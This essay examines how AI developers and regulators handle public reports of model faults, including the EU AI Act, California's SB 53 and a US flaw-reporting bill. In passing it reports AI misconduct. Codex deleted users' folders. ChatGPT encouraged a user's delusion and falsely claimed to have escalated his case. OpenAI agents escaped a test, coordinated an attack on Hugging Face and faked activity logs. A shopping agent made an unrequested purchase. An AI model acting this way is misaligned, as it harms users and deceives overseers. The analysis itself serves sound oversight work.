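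A few reports can be enough to prompt an investigation if the damage is easy to verify, as it is when files go missing. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called "a handful of reports" that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI confirmed that Codex could mistakenly delete a user's home folder, most commonly when the user had given it full access without protections (quoted in Willison, 2026).

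### Why the known cases give no rate

These cases cannot show what share of ordinary users' correct reports developers miss, because a fault usually gets onto the list only after the developer confirms it or a prominent person also runs into it. If the developer never recognized a fault, outsiders cannot tell reports of it from mistaken complaints.

Suppose users correctly report 100 faults to one developer and 1,000 to another, and each developer confirms 80. The public knows about 80 faults at each company, so their records look equally good, but the first developer has missed 20% of the reported faults and the second has missed 92%.

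The known delays also understate the average wait, because they cover only faults that developers eventually recognized. The average includes Sydney's 90 days but omits a fault that users reported two years ago and that the developer still has not recognized.

Other biases make developers look worse than they are. Gupta's post became news because Schmidt found it just after an executive had denied that such complaints existed. Journalists rarely write about users whose reports led to quick fixes. When they search old forums for ignored warnings, they can find one for almost any fault, and they rarely count the equally alarming posts that turned out to be mistaken. The missing faults and the missing successes bias the record in opposite directions, and there is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

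Biologists face a comparable problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch another batch and see how many have marks. Researchers could try something similar with two separate lists of faults. If the lists contain *a* and *b* faults, and *m* faults appear on both, the estimated total is

N = (*a* × *b*) ÷ *m*

Suppose a developer has confirmed 60 faults in a model, and an outside group that collects users' reports has verified 40, of which 20 are also on the developer's list. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120 faults. The two lists together contain 80 different faults, so about 40 would be on neither.

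This method works only if a fault's presence on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. But faults that are easy to reproduce will tend to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. The method would still give outsiders a rough minimum, which is more than they have now. To use it, the outside group would have to verify faults without relying on the developer, and the developer would have to show the group its internal list.

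## What other reporting systems show about the reporter's status

AI developers' internal lists of faults could show whether some people's reports lead to fixes more often than others', but developers publish little of this data. Researchers have made this comparison in software, content moderation and drug safety. In Britain, a public inquiry has examined how the Post Office treated people who reported faults in its accounting system.

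### Who gets a software bug fixed

In 2010, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, studied bug reports for Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. They scored each reporter's reputation on past results:

reputation = earlier reports that led to a fix ÷ (all earlier reports + 1)

The score divides the number of a person's earlier reports that led to fixes by the total number of their earlier reports plus 1. The added 1 prevents someone with a single success from scoring as high as someone with many. One fix from one report gives 0.5, while 100 fixes from 100 reports give 0.99. A person reporting their first bug scores zero because they have no earlier fixes.

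At Microsoft, bugs reported by people with better reputations were more likely to get fixed. So were bugs handled by people who were on the same team or worked near each other. Staff may have trusted familiar names, but the reports may also have been better, since people who have reported important bugs clearly in the past will probably do so again. The findings on teams and offices are about colleagues, so they are better evidence of differences among insiders than of how Microsoft treated the public.

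Being well connected does not always help a reporter. *Categorizing Bugs with Social Networks* (2013) measured how central each reporter had been in the project's network during the month before the report. People score highly if they work with others who are well connected. In Firefox, Thunderbird and NetBeans, the study found that reporters whose bugs were eventually fixed were more central than other reporters. In a fourth open-source project, they were less central.

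Some maintainers openly use a reporter's reputation as a shortcut when judging bug reports. One maintainer interviewed for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug* (2024) called reputation a "precursor for how trustworthy or capable someone is". Maintainers had some reason to want a shortcut, since bounty hunters exaggerated the severity of bugs to earn more and several would report the same bug at once. But seven interviewees also brought up "software ego", the tendency to take a bug report as personal criticism, which could hurt any reporter, whatever their reputation.

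Experiments can separate the effect of who sends a report from the effect of its content. In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, Cetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016) randomly varied whether notices about hacked websites came from an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organization. Detailed notices led to more clean-ups, but the researchers found no evidence that the sender's reputation made a difference.

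In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass and colleagues (2021) studied 4,754 websites with a privacy fault, varying the notice's sender, its wording and whether it came by letter or email. Owners fixed the fault in 76.3% of cases after a letter from legal researchers about compliance with the law, in 33.9% after an email from computer scientists about privacy, and in 9.2% when they got no message. The two messages differed in all three respects, so the sender may account for only part of the gap between them.

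A website owner may get one such notice a year and can check it against their own site. Staff at an AI company have thousands of reports to sort, so they have much more reason to rely on a familiar name.

### Hate speech reported through two channels

European monitors have compared ordinary and privileged channels directly. In spring 2022, 36 organizations sent social media companies 3,634 notices about posts they considered illegal hate speech, 2,765 through channels open to everyone and 869 through channels reserved for *trusted flaggers*, organizations whose notices a platform has agreed to treat as expert. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher through the trusted channels, up from a gap of 13.5 points the year before. The companies removed 63.6% of the posts overall. If the overall rate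 was calculated from all the notices combined, they removed about 58% of posts reported through the ordinary channels and 83% of those reported through the trusted ones.

The same organizations used both channels, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference in expertise. Reviewers could also look at the post itself without reproducing anything, which rules out the other common explanation that some reports are harder to reproduce.

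However, the organizations did not choose channels at random. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* describes the usual procedure, in which monitors first report a post as ordinary users, then report it again as trusted flaggers if the company ignores them. The trusted reports therefore include posts that the company had already left online. If those were harder cases, the figures understate the advantage of the trusted channel. But a second report also gives the company more time and another chance to review the post, which would make the figures overstate that advantage.

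The same problem affects more recent Spanish figures. Spain's Ministry of Inclusion said that platforms removed 62% of the racist messages it reported to them in December 2025. They removed 14% within a day and 38% after the ministry reported the messages as a trusted flagger. Some of the 38% might have come down after a second ordinary notice.

By late 2025, the advantage had reversed at Meta. *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), from INACH, an international network of groups that oppose online hate, covers a European monitoring round in November and December 2025. The table shows the report's removal rates alongside the Commission's 2022 figures for how often companies gave reporters any feedback.

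| Platform | Feedback to ordinary users, 2022 | Feedback to trusted flaggers, 2022 | Removed after ordinary notices, 2025 | Removed after trusted notices, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 80.7% | 97.7% | 60.4% | 35.5% |
| Instagram | 63.8% | 98.1% | 39.2% | 17.4% |
| TikTok | 71.9% | 91.3% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| X (Twitter) | 54.4% | 63.1% | About 53% | 52.6% |
| YouTube | 8% | 70.3% | 26.9% | No figure |

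In 2022, every platform answered trusted flaggers more often than ordinary users, and YouTube answered them almost nine times as often. In 2025, Facebook and Instagram removed far fewer of the posts that trusted partners reported. Meta may have been stricter with these partners, or they may again have used that channel for posts that Meta had already left up after an ordinary notice. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that most of the companies tested disputed a significant share of the cases or classified them as errors, often apparently because monitors had used the wrong channel. The Commission also warns against comparing the 2025 results with earlier rounds, because its method had changed.

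Results from Slovakia suggest the opposite. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarizes work by digiQ, a Slovak organization whose data INACH had not yet included in its own totals. Platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content that digiQ flagged through expert channels. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary notices. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online.

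The language of the reported content could matter more than the reporting channel. In Malta, expert monitors translated the hateful comments they reported, but the platforms took down no text or video in Maltese. INACH attributes this to a lack of data on Maltese.

A platform's refusal to act on a report is also weak evidence that the report was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears complaints about platforms' decisions, overturned 83% of the decisions it examined in which TikTok had left up possible hate speech, according to Euronews (2026). The lowest figure was 58%, for YouTube. People presumably appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate across all refusals should be lower.

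### When privileged reporters wait too

Article 22 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to prioritize notices from "trusted flaggers". National regulators grant this status to organizations that show expertise, independence from platforms and accurate reporting, and can withdraw it if an organization's notices are poor.

*There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) draws on accounts from representatives of seven organizations accredited as trusted flaggers. One organization had spent more than 200 hours over six or seven months on its application. Another could report only 20 links at a time to Meta, where it had previously sent whole reports by email. A third was asked by a platform for more information, and then the platform stopped answering. Accreditation brings no extra money, and Sekwenz and colleagues expect some causes to gain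 trusted flaggers while others are left behind.

Platforms may also promise priority without giving it in practice. e-Enfance (2026), a French child-protection association, ranked platforms by the reporting routes they offer trusted flaggers. X, Pinterest, Roblox and Reddit mention trusted flaggers on their forms and promise them priority in principle, but do not let them track their notices. Temu, Twitch and several others use a general form or email address that does not mention trusted flaggers, so staff may treat trusted flaggers' notices like anyone else's.

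Meta's Trusted Partner program is older and voluntary. In early 2023 it had 465 member organizations in 122 countries, many of them in places where Meta had little local knowledge. Members reported death threats, hacked accounts and incitement to violence through a private channel. For *Safety at Stake* (2023), Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media and is itself a member, interviewed or surveyed 24 members. Almost all those interviewed had waited more than a month for some responses. Internews waited 232 days for an answer about posts inciting violence against LGBT people, and Meta then left the posts up. Two partners had stopped reporting because the channel was unresponsive.

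Response times differed greatly by country. After the Russian invasion of 2022, Meta typically answered its Ukrainian partners within 24 to 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months for answers to similar reports about the war in Tigray. Meta had not answered the Ukrainian partners this quickly before the invasion, so it evidently could respond faster when it gave a country priority.

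Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best experiences contacted Meta employees they knew, often through WhatsApp or Signal. One partner's results improved dramatically when Meta assigned a new employee to the partner's country, although the partner's standing had not changed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the same dependence on personal contacts at AI companies, so even people with access to a gated channel may get good results only if they can bypass it through someone they know.

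Meta objected that a small sample could not represent the whole program, and said it generally expected to handle reports within one to five days. Its later figures partly support both sides. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) puts the median turnaround at 1.02 days in the second quarter of 2022 and 0.87 days two years later, although the number of reported items had quadrupled to over 49,200. The share of cases that took longer than five days fell from 31%, when Internews was preparing its review, to 19% in 2024. One partner had told Internews that most answers came within five days but about a fifth took weeks or never arrived, which is consistent with Meta's numbers. An AI developer that published only its median response time could hide similar delays.

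### What patients add to doctors' reports

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, and a single report rarely proves anything. A patient who gets a headache after taking a tablet may have had one coming anyway, much as a single strange answer from a chatbot may be an accident of sampling. Regulators therefore look for combinations of drug and symptom that occur unusually often. One common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*:

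ratio = share of reports on this drug that mention the symptom ÷ share of reports on all other drugs that mention it

If 10 of 200 reports on one drug (5%) mention ringing in the ears, compared with 1% of reports on other drugs, the ratio is 5. This is a potential *signal* for the regulator to investigate, but it does not show that the drug caused the ringing.

Patients across Britain have been able to report suspected drug reactions directly to the regulator's Yellow Card scheme since 2005. Avery, Anderson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'* (2011), compared two years of reports from patients and health professionals. Patients sent about a fifth of the 26,129 reports. They listed a median of three suspected reactions per report, compared with two for professionals, and described them in more detail. They also explained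 more often how the reactions had affected their lives, which a doctor might not know or might leave out.

Adding the patients' reports to the professionals' produced 47 new potential signals of serious reactions missing from the drugs' official product information. The combined data lost some signals found in the professionals' reports alone, because extra reports change both halves of the ratio, but it gained more than it lost. The evaluation counted signals to investigate, not confirmed side effects.

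This is the best evidence from another field that ordinary people can report things that experts miss. It depended on a form with standard questions and a regulator that pooled the answers. Patients did not have to prove that the drug caused the reaction, whereas people who report to an AI company's bounty program usually have to provide a working demonstration. Pooling would be harder for AI developers because a chatbot may change several times in the time a regulator would need to collect 200 reports, while a drug's composition is fixed.

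### The Post Office's Horizon system

The Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, around 2000. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most local branches had to account for any money Horizon recorded as missing. They began to complain almost immediately that the system sometimes produced false data, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction*. The complaints grew louder over the years and members of Parliament took up the subpostmasters' cause, but the Post Office kept denying that Horizon produced false data.

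The Post Office prosecuted many postmasters for theft and false accounting. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports the inquiry's finding that senior figures should have known the Horizon system was faulty. In a statement from the Post Office (2025), its chair, Nigel Railton, apologized and said that the organization "did not listen to postmasters".

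Most of the usual reasons for ignoring a report don't explain this case well. The Post Office knew who the subpostmasters were, had contracts with them and had trusted them with its money. They also complained for years and eventually organized. They lacked technical proof mainly because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have supplied it. AI users are in a similar position when they can't see the server logs or find out which version of a model answered them.

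The Post Office also had a strong interest in disbelieving the subpostmasters, because admitting that Horizon could show a shortfall that didn't exist would have undermined its prosecutions. How far executives deceived themselves and how far they deceived others is a separate question. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the first volume of the final report deals mainly with compensation and the human impact, while the inquiry's wider remit includes what executives knew and when.

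AI companies do not prosecute users for complaining about a chatbot, so users rarely face comparable consequences. But the subpostmasters were not believed even with support from members of Parliament, which suggests that powerful allies may achieve little when an organization has much to lose by admitting a fault.

### Testimonial injustice and its rivals

One explanation for such failures is *testimonial injustice*, a term the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when a listener believes a speaker less than they should because of a prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black defendant, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth.

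Fricker's account of testimonial injustice excludes honest mistakes about someone's credibility and some uses of generalizations. For example, a reviewer who reads reports from proven experts first may be relying on an accurate generalization. Assuming that a person with poor English cannot have found a real flaw is much closer to the injustice Fricker describes.

People cannot disbelieve a report they have not read, but Fricker also describes a *pre-emptive* form of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice stops people from asking a speaker at all. A developer might fit that description if it kept ordinary users out of its gated channels because it thought them too ignorant to notice anything useful, but it would not if it kept them out because it had only four reviewers.

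Three possible explanations do not involve prejudice: ordinary users may supply weaker evidence, engineers may be unable to reproduce what they report, or staff may have too many reports to read. Evidence from other fields supports all three to some degree. Cetin and colleagues found that detail in a report helped, but found no such effect for the reporter's reputation. *Auto-completing Bug Reports for Android Applications* (2017) compared bug reports that inexperienced people wrote using either a conventional tracker or a tool that helped them record the steps. Other participants failed to reproduce the bug in 15 cases with the tracker and in 8 with the tool. The reporting form may therefore cause much of what looks like a weakness in the reporter, although some participants found the tool's reports hard to read, and those reports did not make reproduction any faster.

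Even so, names can influence how experts judge identical evidence. *Pandora's Box* describes an experiment by a group at the University of Innsbruck, which invited 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known former student. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name. Reviewers who saw Smith's name rated the paper highest, and 23% of them recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. However, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign that reviewers of abstracts favored prestigious countries and institutions.

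It is rational to give a reporter's status some weight, but that weight should shrink as the evidence improves. Suppose that 1 in 5 reports from accepted testers describe real flaws, compared with 1 in 1,000 from the public, and that a reporter attaches a demonstration that is 1,000 times as likely to accompany a real flaw as a false alarm. The chance that the flaw is real is then 99.6% for the tester and 50% for the member of the public. If engineers reproduce the behavior, and the combined evidence is now 100,000 times as likely for a real flaw as for a false alarm, the chances rise to almost 100% and 99%. A developer then has hardly any reason to treat the two people differently. If the member of the public still waits longer for a fix, prejudice or favoritism becomes a more plausible explanation than caution.

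### A matched-report experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of AI developers that could tell these explanations apart. The obvious design is to send them matched reports of the same real flaws under different identities. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Expected result with matched reports |
|---|---|
| Prejudice about the reporter | Staff treat identical reports differently, even when the evidence is strong |
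| Weaker evidence | The gap disappears, because the evidence is now the same |
| Poor reproducibility | The gap disappears, and a full transcript helps everyone |
| Too many reports | The gap disappears within one queue but remains between queues |

The number of reports needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of reports in the two groups that receive a substantive reply, meaning one that engages with the particular fault. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding one that does not exist, each group needs about

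n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If developers answer 50% of experts and 30% of ordinary users, a study would need about 90 reports per group to detect the difference. If they answer 10% and 5%, it would need about 430. The larger number may be more realistic for an open form. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported 20 harmful answers to OpenAI, it received one reply, a rate of 5%.

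Finding enough flaws would be difficult. If one company received two reports of the same flaw, staff might close the second as a duplicate or take it more seriously because of the first. Researchers could avoid this by finding 45 flaws that each affect the models of the same four companies, and reporting each flaw once to each company. For each flaw, two companies chosen at random would receive the report from an ordinary user and the other two from an expert. That would make 180 reports, 90 from each type of reporter. The result would be an average across the four companies, because 45 reports to each would be too few to judge any one of them.

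Researchers could also vary the evidence, so that half the reports in each group include a full transcript and exact steps while the rest describe the problem in everyday words. They could then test, with relatively few reports, whether good evidence helps overall. Testing whether it helps ordinary users more than experts would take about four times as many reports to detect a difference of the same size.

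People who do not know which group a report belongs to should judge the replies. The researchers would also have to decide in advance when to start measuring response time. At a workshop held by Sekwenz and colleagues, trusted flaggers disagreed about whether to start when they submit a notice or when the platform acknowledges it. For AI developers, submission seems the better starting point, because they may never acknowledge some reports.

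### Ethics of the experiment

The simplest version of such a study would use invented people, which would mean lying to staff and probably breaking the developers' terms of use. Using real volunteers could avoid most of these problems. For example, a retired teacher and a well-known security researcher could each reproduce a flaw on their own account and report it under their own name, using text the research team had prepared. Everything in the reports would be true, although staff would not know they were part of a study.

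The reports would still take staff time away from other reports. At ten minutes each, 180 reports would take 30 hours to read and 860 would take about 143 hours, not counting any attempt to reproduce the problems. That seems like little time for four large companies to spend over several months to find out whether their channels work. However, researchers should leave out staged suicidal crises, because a reviewer handling a fictional emergency may keep a real person waiting.

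Dangerous flaws are a harder problem because the experiment measures what happens when a company ignores a report, and a researcher who knows about a serious flaw cannot just record six months without a reply. The team could exclude any flaw that might cause grave harm and send every other unanswered report to a working contact after, say, 14 days. It would learn less about very slow repairs but could still compare the replies.

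The developers could also agree to the test beforehand. Social media companies already accept a "mystery shopping" exercise of up to six weeks under Europe's code of conduct on hate speech. They know roughly that monitors will be reporting, but large differences between channels still appeared in 2022. An AI developer might still put its best staff on the queue for six weeks, so a window of a year would be better. The published results should cover the company as a whole, so that individual reviewers aren't punished for following its rules.

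A developer willing to cooperate could run a simpler version without test reports. It could hide the sender's name, employer and customer status from reviewers for a random half of incoming reports, then compare decisions on the two halves. Some reporters would reveal who they are in the text, which would make any effect of status look smaller than it is. But all the reports would be real, and nobody would have to deceive the staff.

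## Laws that require developers or governments to take public reports

AI developers can mostly decide what to do with reports from the public. The European Union and California have limited this freedom a little, mainly by requiring developers to report the most serious incidents to officials. Both also let ordinary people write to the authorities directly. A bill in the US Congress would cover many more kinds of report but leave reporting voluntary.

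These laws are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose that over a month of conversation a chatbot persuades a user that the world's safety depends on a discovery they have made, much as ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks. No one has died or been physically injured. The user recovers, has kept the whole transcript, and wants someone with authority to look at the model.

### The EU's AI Act

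Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products are safe. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone died and 2 if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. The provider must also investigate, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

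A *serious incident* includes a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to serious harm to a person's health. The definition does not limit this to physical health, so a month of delusion could well qualify. The test case still isn't covered, because the high-risk category mainly consists of safety parts in regulated products and listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and a general chatbot is not on the list.

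The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses. The deluded user's chatbot would fall outside Article 73 under either timetable.

Article 85, also due to apply from August 2026, is more promising because anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, without having to show an injury. They do have to point to a breach, and the closest is probably the ban on AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. If the chatbot falsely claimed to have escalated the conversation, as ChatGPT did with Brooks, the user could cite that as deception. The developer would presumably reply that the ban covers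 only purposeful deception and that nobody had built the model to deceive.

The authority must take such complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the person who complained to an investigation or a decision.

The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Since August 2025, their providers have had to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how. Signatories must let users and other outsiders report incidents to them through clear channels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases.

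A signatory that finds a serious incident has between 2 and 15 days to report it to the authorities, depending on severity. The report must include the chain of events, the model's part in them and a root cause analysis. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

This is the deluded user's best route in Europe, but it depends on the developer recognizing that the user's message describes an incident. If staff reply with advice about settings, as OpenAI's support desk did to Brooks, nobody at the company knows there is an incident to report, and the deadline may never start. The four-weekly updates go to officials, so the user could hear nothing for months.

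The EU's Digital Services Act, which also gives trusted flaggers their priority, requires a service that hosts users' content to confirm that it has received a notice of illegal content and tell the sender what it decided. Flattering someone into a delusion is not obviously illegal content, so this duty would probably not help the deluded user. But it suggests that lawmakers could reasonably require replies to reports of AI flaws too.

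### California's reporting portal

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to give both developers and members of the public a way to report a *critical safety incident*. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal where both can report confidentially, but few people misled by a chatbot would think to look on an emergency agency's cybersecurity page.

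The law requires the form to cover only four points: the date, a short description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, and the reasons why it qualifies. An ordinary user would struggle with the last one, because only four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
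- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A *catastrophic risk* is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

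The test case satisfies none of these. There was no bodily injury, and the model deceived the user, not the developer. Thousands of similar delusions would not obviously change the result, because each would be a separate incident and encouraging a delusion is not on the list of dangerous conduct.

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Last summer some of the agents escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

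This reading is open to dispute. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The law excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The Office could still argue that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. A frightened user is unlikely to work out what the form is for when lawyers could disagree about whether it covers an attack by 700 agents.

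### What California owes the person reporting

The Office "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review reports from the public. It can therefore legally leave every public report unopened, and it does not have to answer any of them. The EU makes a similar distinction. Its authorities have seven days to act on a provider's report under Article 73, but they only have to take complaints from the public into account.

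The Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. Its first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The annual report will contain anonymized totals covering only critical safety incidents that the Office has reviewed. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a low figure means that the public sent few valid reports or that staff read few of them. SB 53 exempts the public's reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them.

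Some employees get a much better channel. A large developer must let workers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents report anonymously if they believe it is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It must send them monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, though it need not show a report to anyone the report accuses. These workers need more protection than users because they could lose their jobs, but users would also benefit from monthly updates.

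SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, which must include a way for a "natural person" to communicate with the company itself. The deluded user could use this channel without proving that anything catastrophic had happened. However, the law does not require anybody to read the message, so an email address with an automated reply might be enough.

Critics think the law's scope is too narrow in other ways. CalMatters (2025) reports that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination. The law also does not cover systems that governments use to score people, and these scores can lead to fraud accusations or the loss of services.

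Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Large developers that fail to report an incident face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek this penalty, so the deluded user could not sue under the law even if their case met the definition.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on November 18 that include expanded incident reporting and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement does not say whether the expanded reporting would cover psychological harm. The state could improve the existing channel without a new law, because SB 53 does not stop the Office from reading every public report or a random sample. Singer,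 Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat how to sort incident information as a choice California still has to make.

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California allows 15 days in most cases and 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's shorter standard deadline should help officials respond to an attack. Like SB 53, though, RAISE is about catastrophic harm, so it would almost certainly not cover one person's delusion. CSIS adds that, unlike most of the frameworks it compared, RAISE has no whistleblower protections.

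### The flaw-reporting bill in Congress

The bill that best covers the test case has not become law. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, on June 18, 2026, and the House referred it to its science committee (U.S. Congress, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January.

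Ross then offered a replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). It would have NIST run a voluntary program for collecting and tracking AI flaws, and either create a national database or adapt an existing one. NIST could also let a university or research institution run the database. The bill's definition of a flaw follows the one Longpre and colleagues use almost word for word. Knight (2026) reports in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* that members of the group behind FLARE-AI advised on the bill, which probably explains the similarity.

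A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions would meet this definition if it broke a stated or implied safety policy. The user would not need to prove an injury or a billion dollars in damage.

It is unclear whether individual users could submit reports under the bill. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, describes a program through which developers can disclose vulnerabilities. The bill's replacement text has NIST study how companies, academics, nonprofits, civil society groups and public bodies might share reports, but does not mention individual users. NIST could still include them when it writes the procedures, or a nonprofit could submit reports on their behalf.

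The bill is more cautious about *incidents* than about flaws. NIST would first bring people together to assess whether voluntary tracking of incidents would be useful and worth the cost. It would have to report to Congress on the whole program within three years of the bill's enactment. Developers would not have to fix anything listed in the database or reply to whoever reported it.

| Route | Who may report | Would the delusion count? | What the recipient must do |
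|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No | Take measures within seven days |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Only as an alleged breach of the Act | Take the complaint into account |
| EU code of practice | Users and others, to the developer | Possibly, as serious harm to health | Report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| California, SB 53 portal | Developers and the public | No | Review developers' reports |
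| H.R. 9333 (not law) | Not settled for individual users | Yes, as a flaw | Run a database |

None of these routes guarantees the user an answer. The pattern in the rest of the table probably has a political cause, since lawmakers find it easier to impose duties that few events trigger. A broad definition with a weak duty can still be useful if it produces a public record of flaws that developers would rather not discuss. But the deluded user would get only a database entry, with no assurance that anyone at the company had seen it.

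### Weak reports and cost

Broad reporting schemes could attract more reports than anyone can use. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that many of the reports may not be serious. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping requirements would burden developers and might not produce useful information. He would prefer to focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities.

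Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, proposes two tiers of reporting. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction. They could choose whether to report near misses and ordinary failures, such as the shopping agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. This would keep costs down, but the test case would fall in the voluntary tier, so a company could choose not to report it.

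Thierer's objection is stronger against duties on companies than against a duty on the government to read the reports it receives. If California received 10,000 public reports a year and staff spent ten minutes on each, reading them would take about 1,670 hours, or less than one full-time job. Investigating the promising ones would take more time, and a well-publicized portal might get far more than 10,000. But British patients' reports of drug side effects showed that a modest number of reports on a well-designed form can be worth reading.

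### Records that lawyers can use

The liability objection is harder to answer. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains it in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). A plaintiff has to establish a harm to win damages, and an incident report describes one in writing. If the developer investigates honestly, its report may also explain what caused the harm and who knew about it. A court can order the company to hand over the report, so the companies that understand AI failures best have a reason not to write them down.

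The risk has grown recently. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other suits awaited the outcome. McGregor also points to a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. Thierer thinks a reporting policy that invited litigation would be unlikely to be implemented.

Jeanmarie replies that good records reduce a company's legal risk, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably. Records showing that it tracked incidents, learned from them and improved its product are evidence of due diligence. This is a good answer for a developer that acts on what it learns. But a developer that logged 500 reports of delusions and changed nothing would have documented its own negligence, so its lawyers might well prefer that it had not kept count.

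The objection is weaker for reports that come from the public. Brooks had his own copies of his emails to OpenAI and the replies, so OpenAI could not have kept them out of court by declining to open an incident file. Ignoring a user's written warning could look worse to a jury than investigating it. A company's internal analysis is more sensitive because only the company has it.

Lawmakers could protect that analysis by limiting how plaintiffs may use it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not make them inadmissible in lawsuits. Broad protection would have a drawback, since a person harmed by a chatbot may have no other way to prove what the developer knew.

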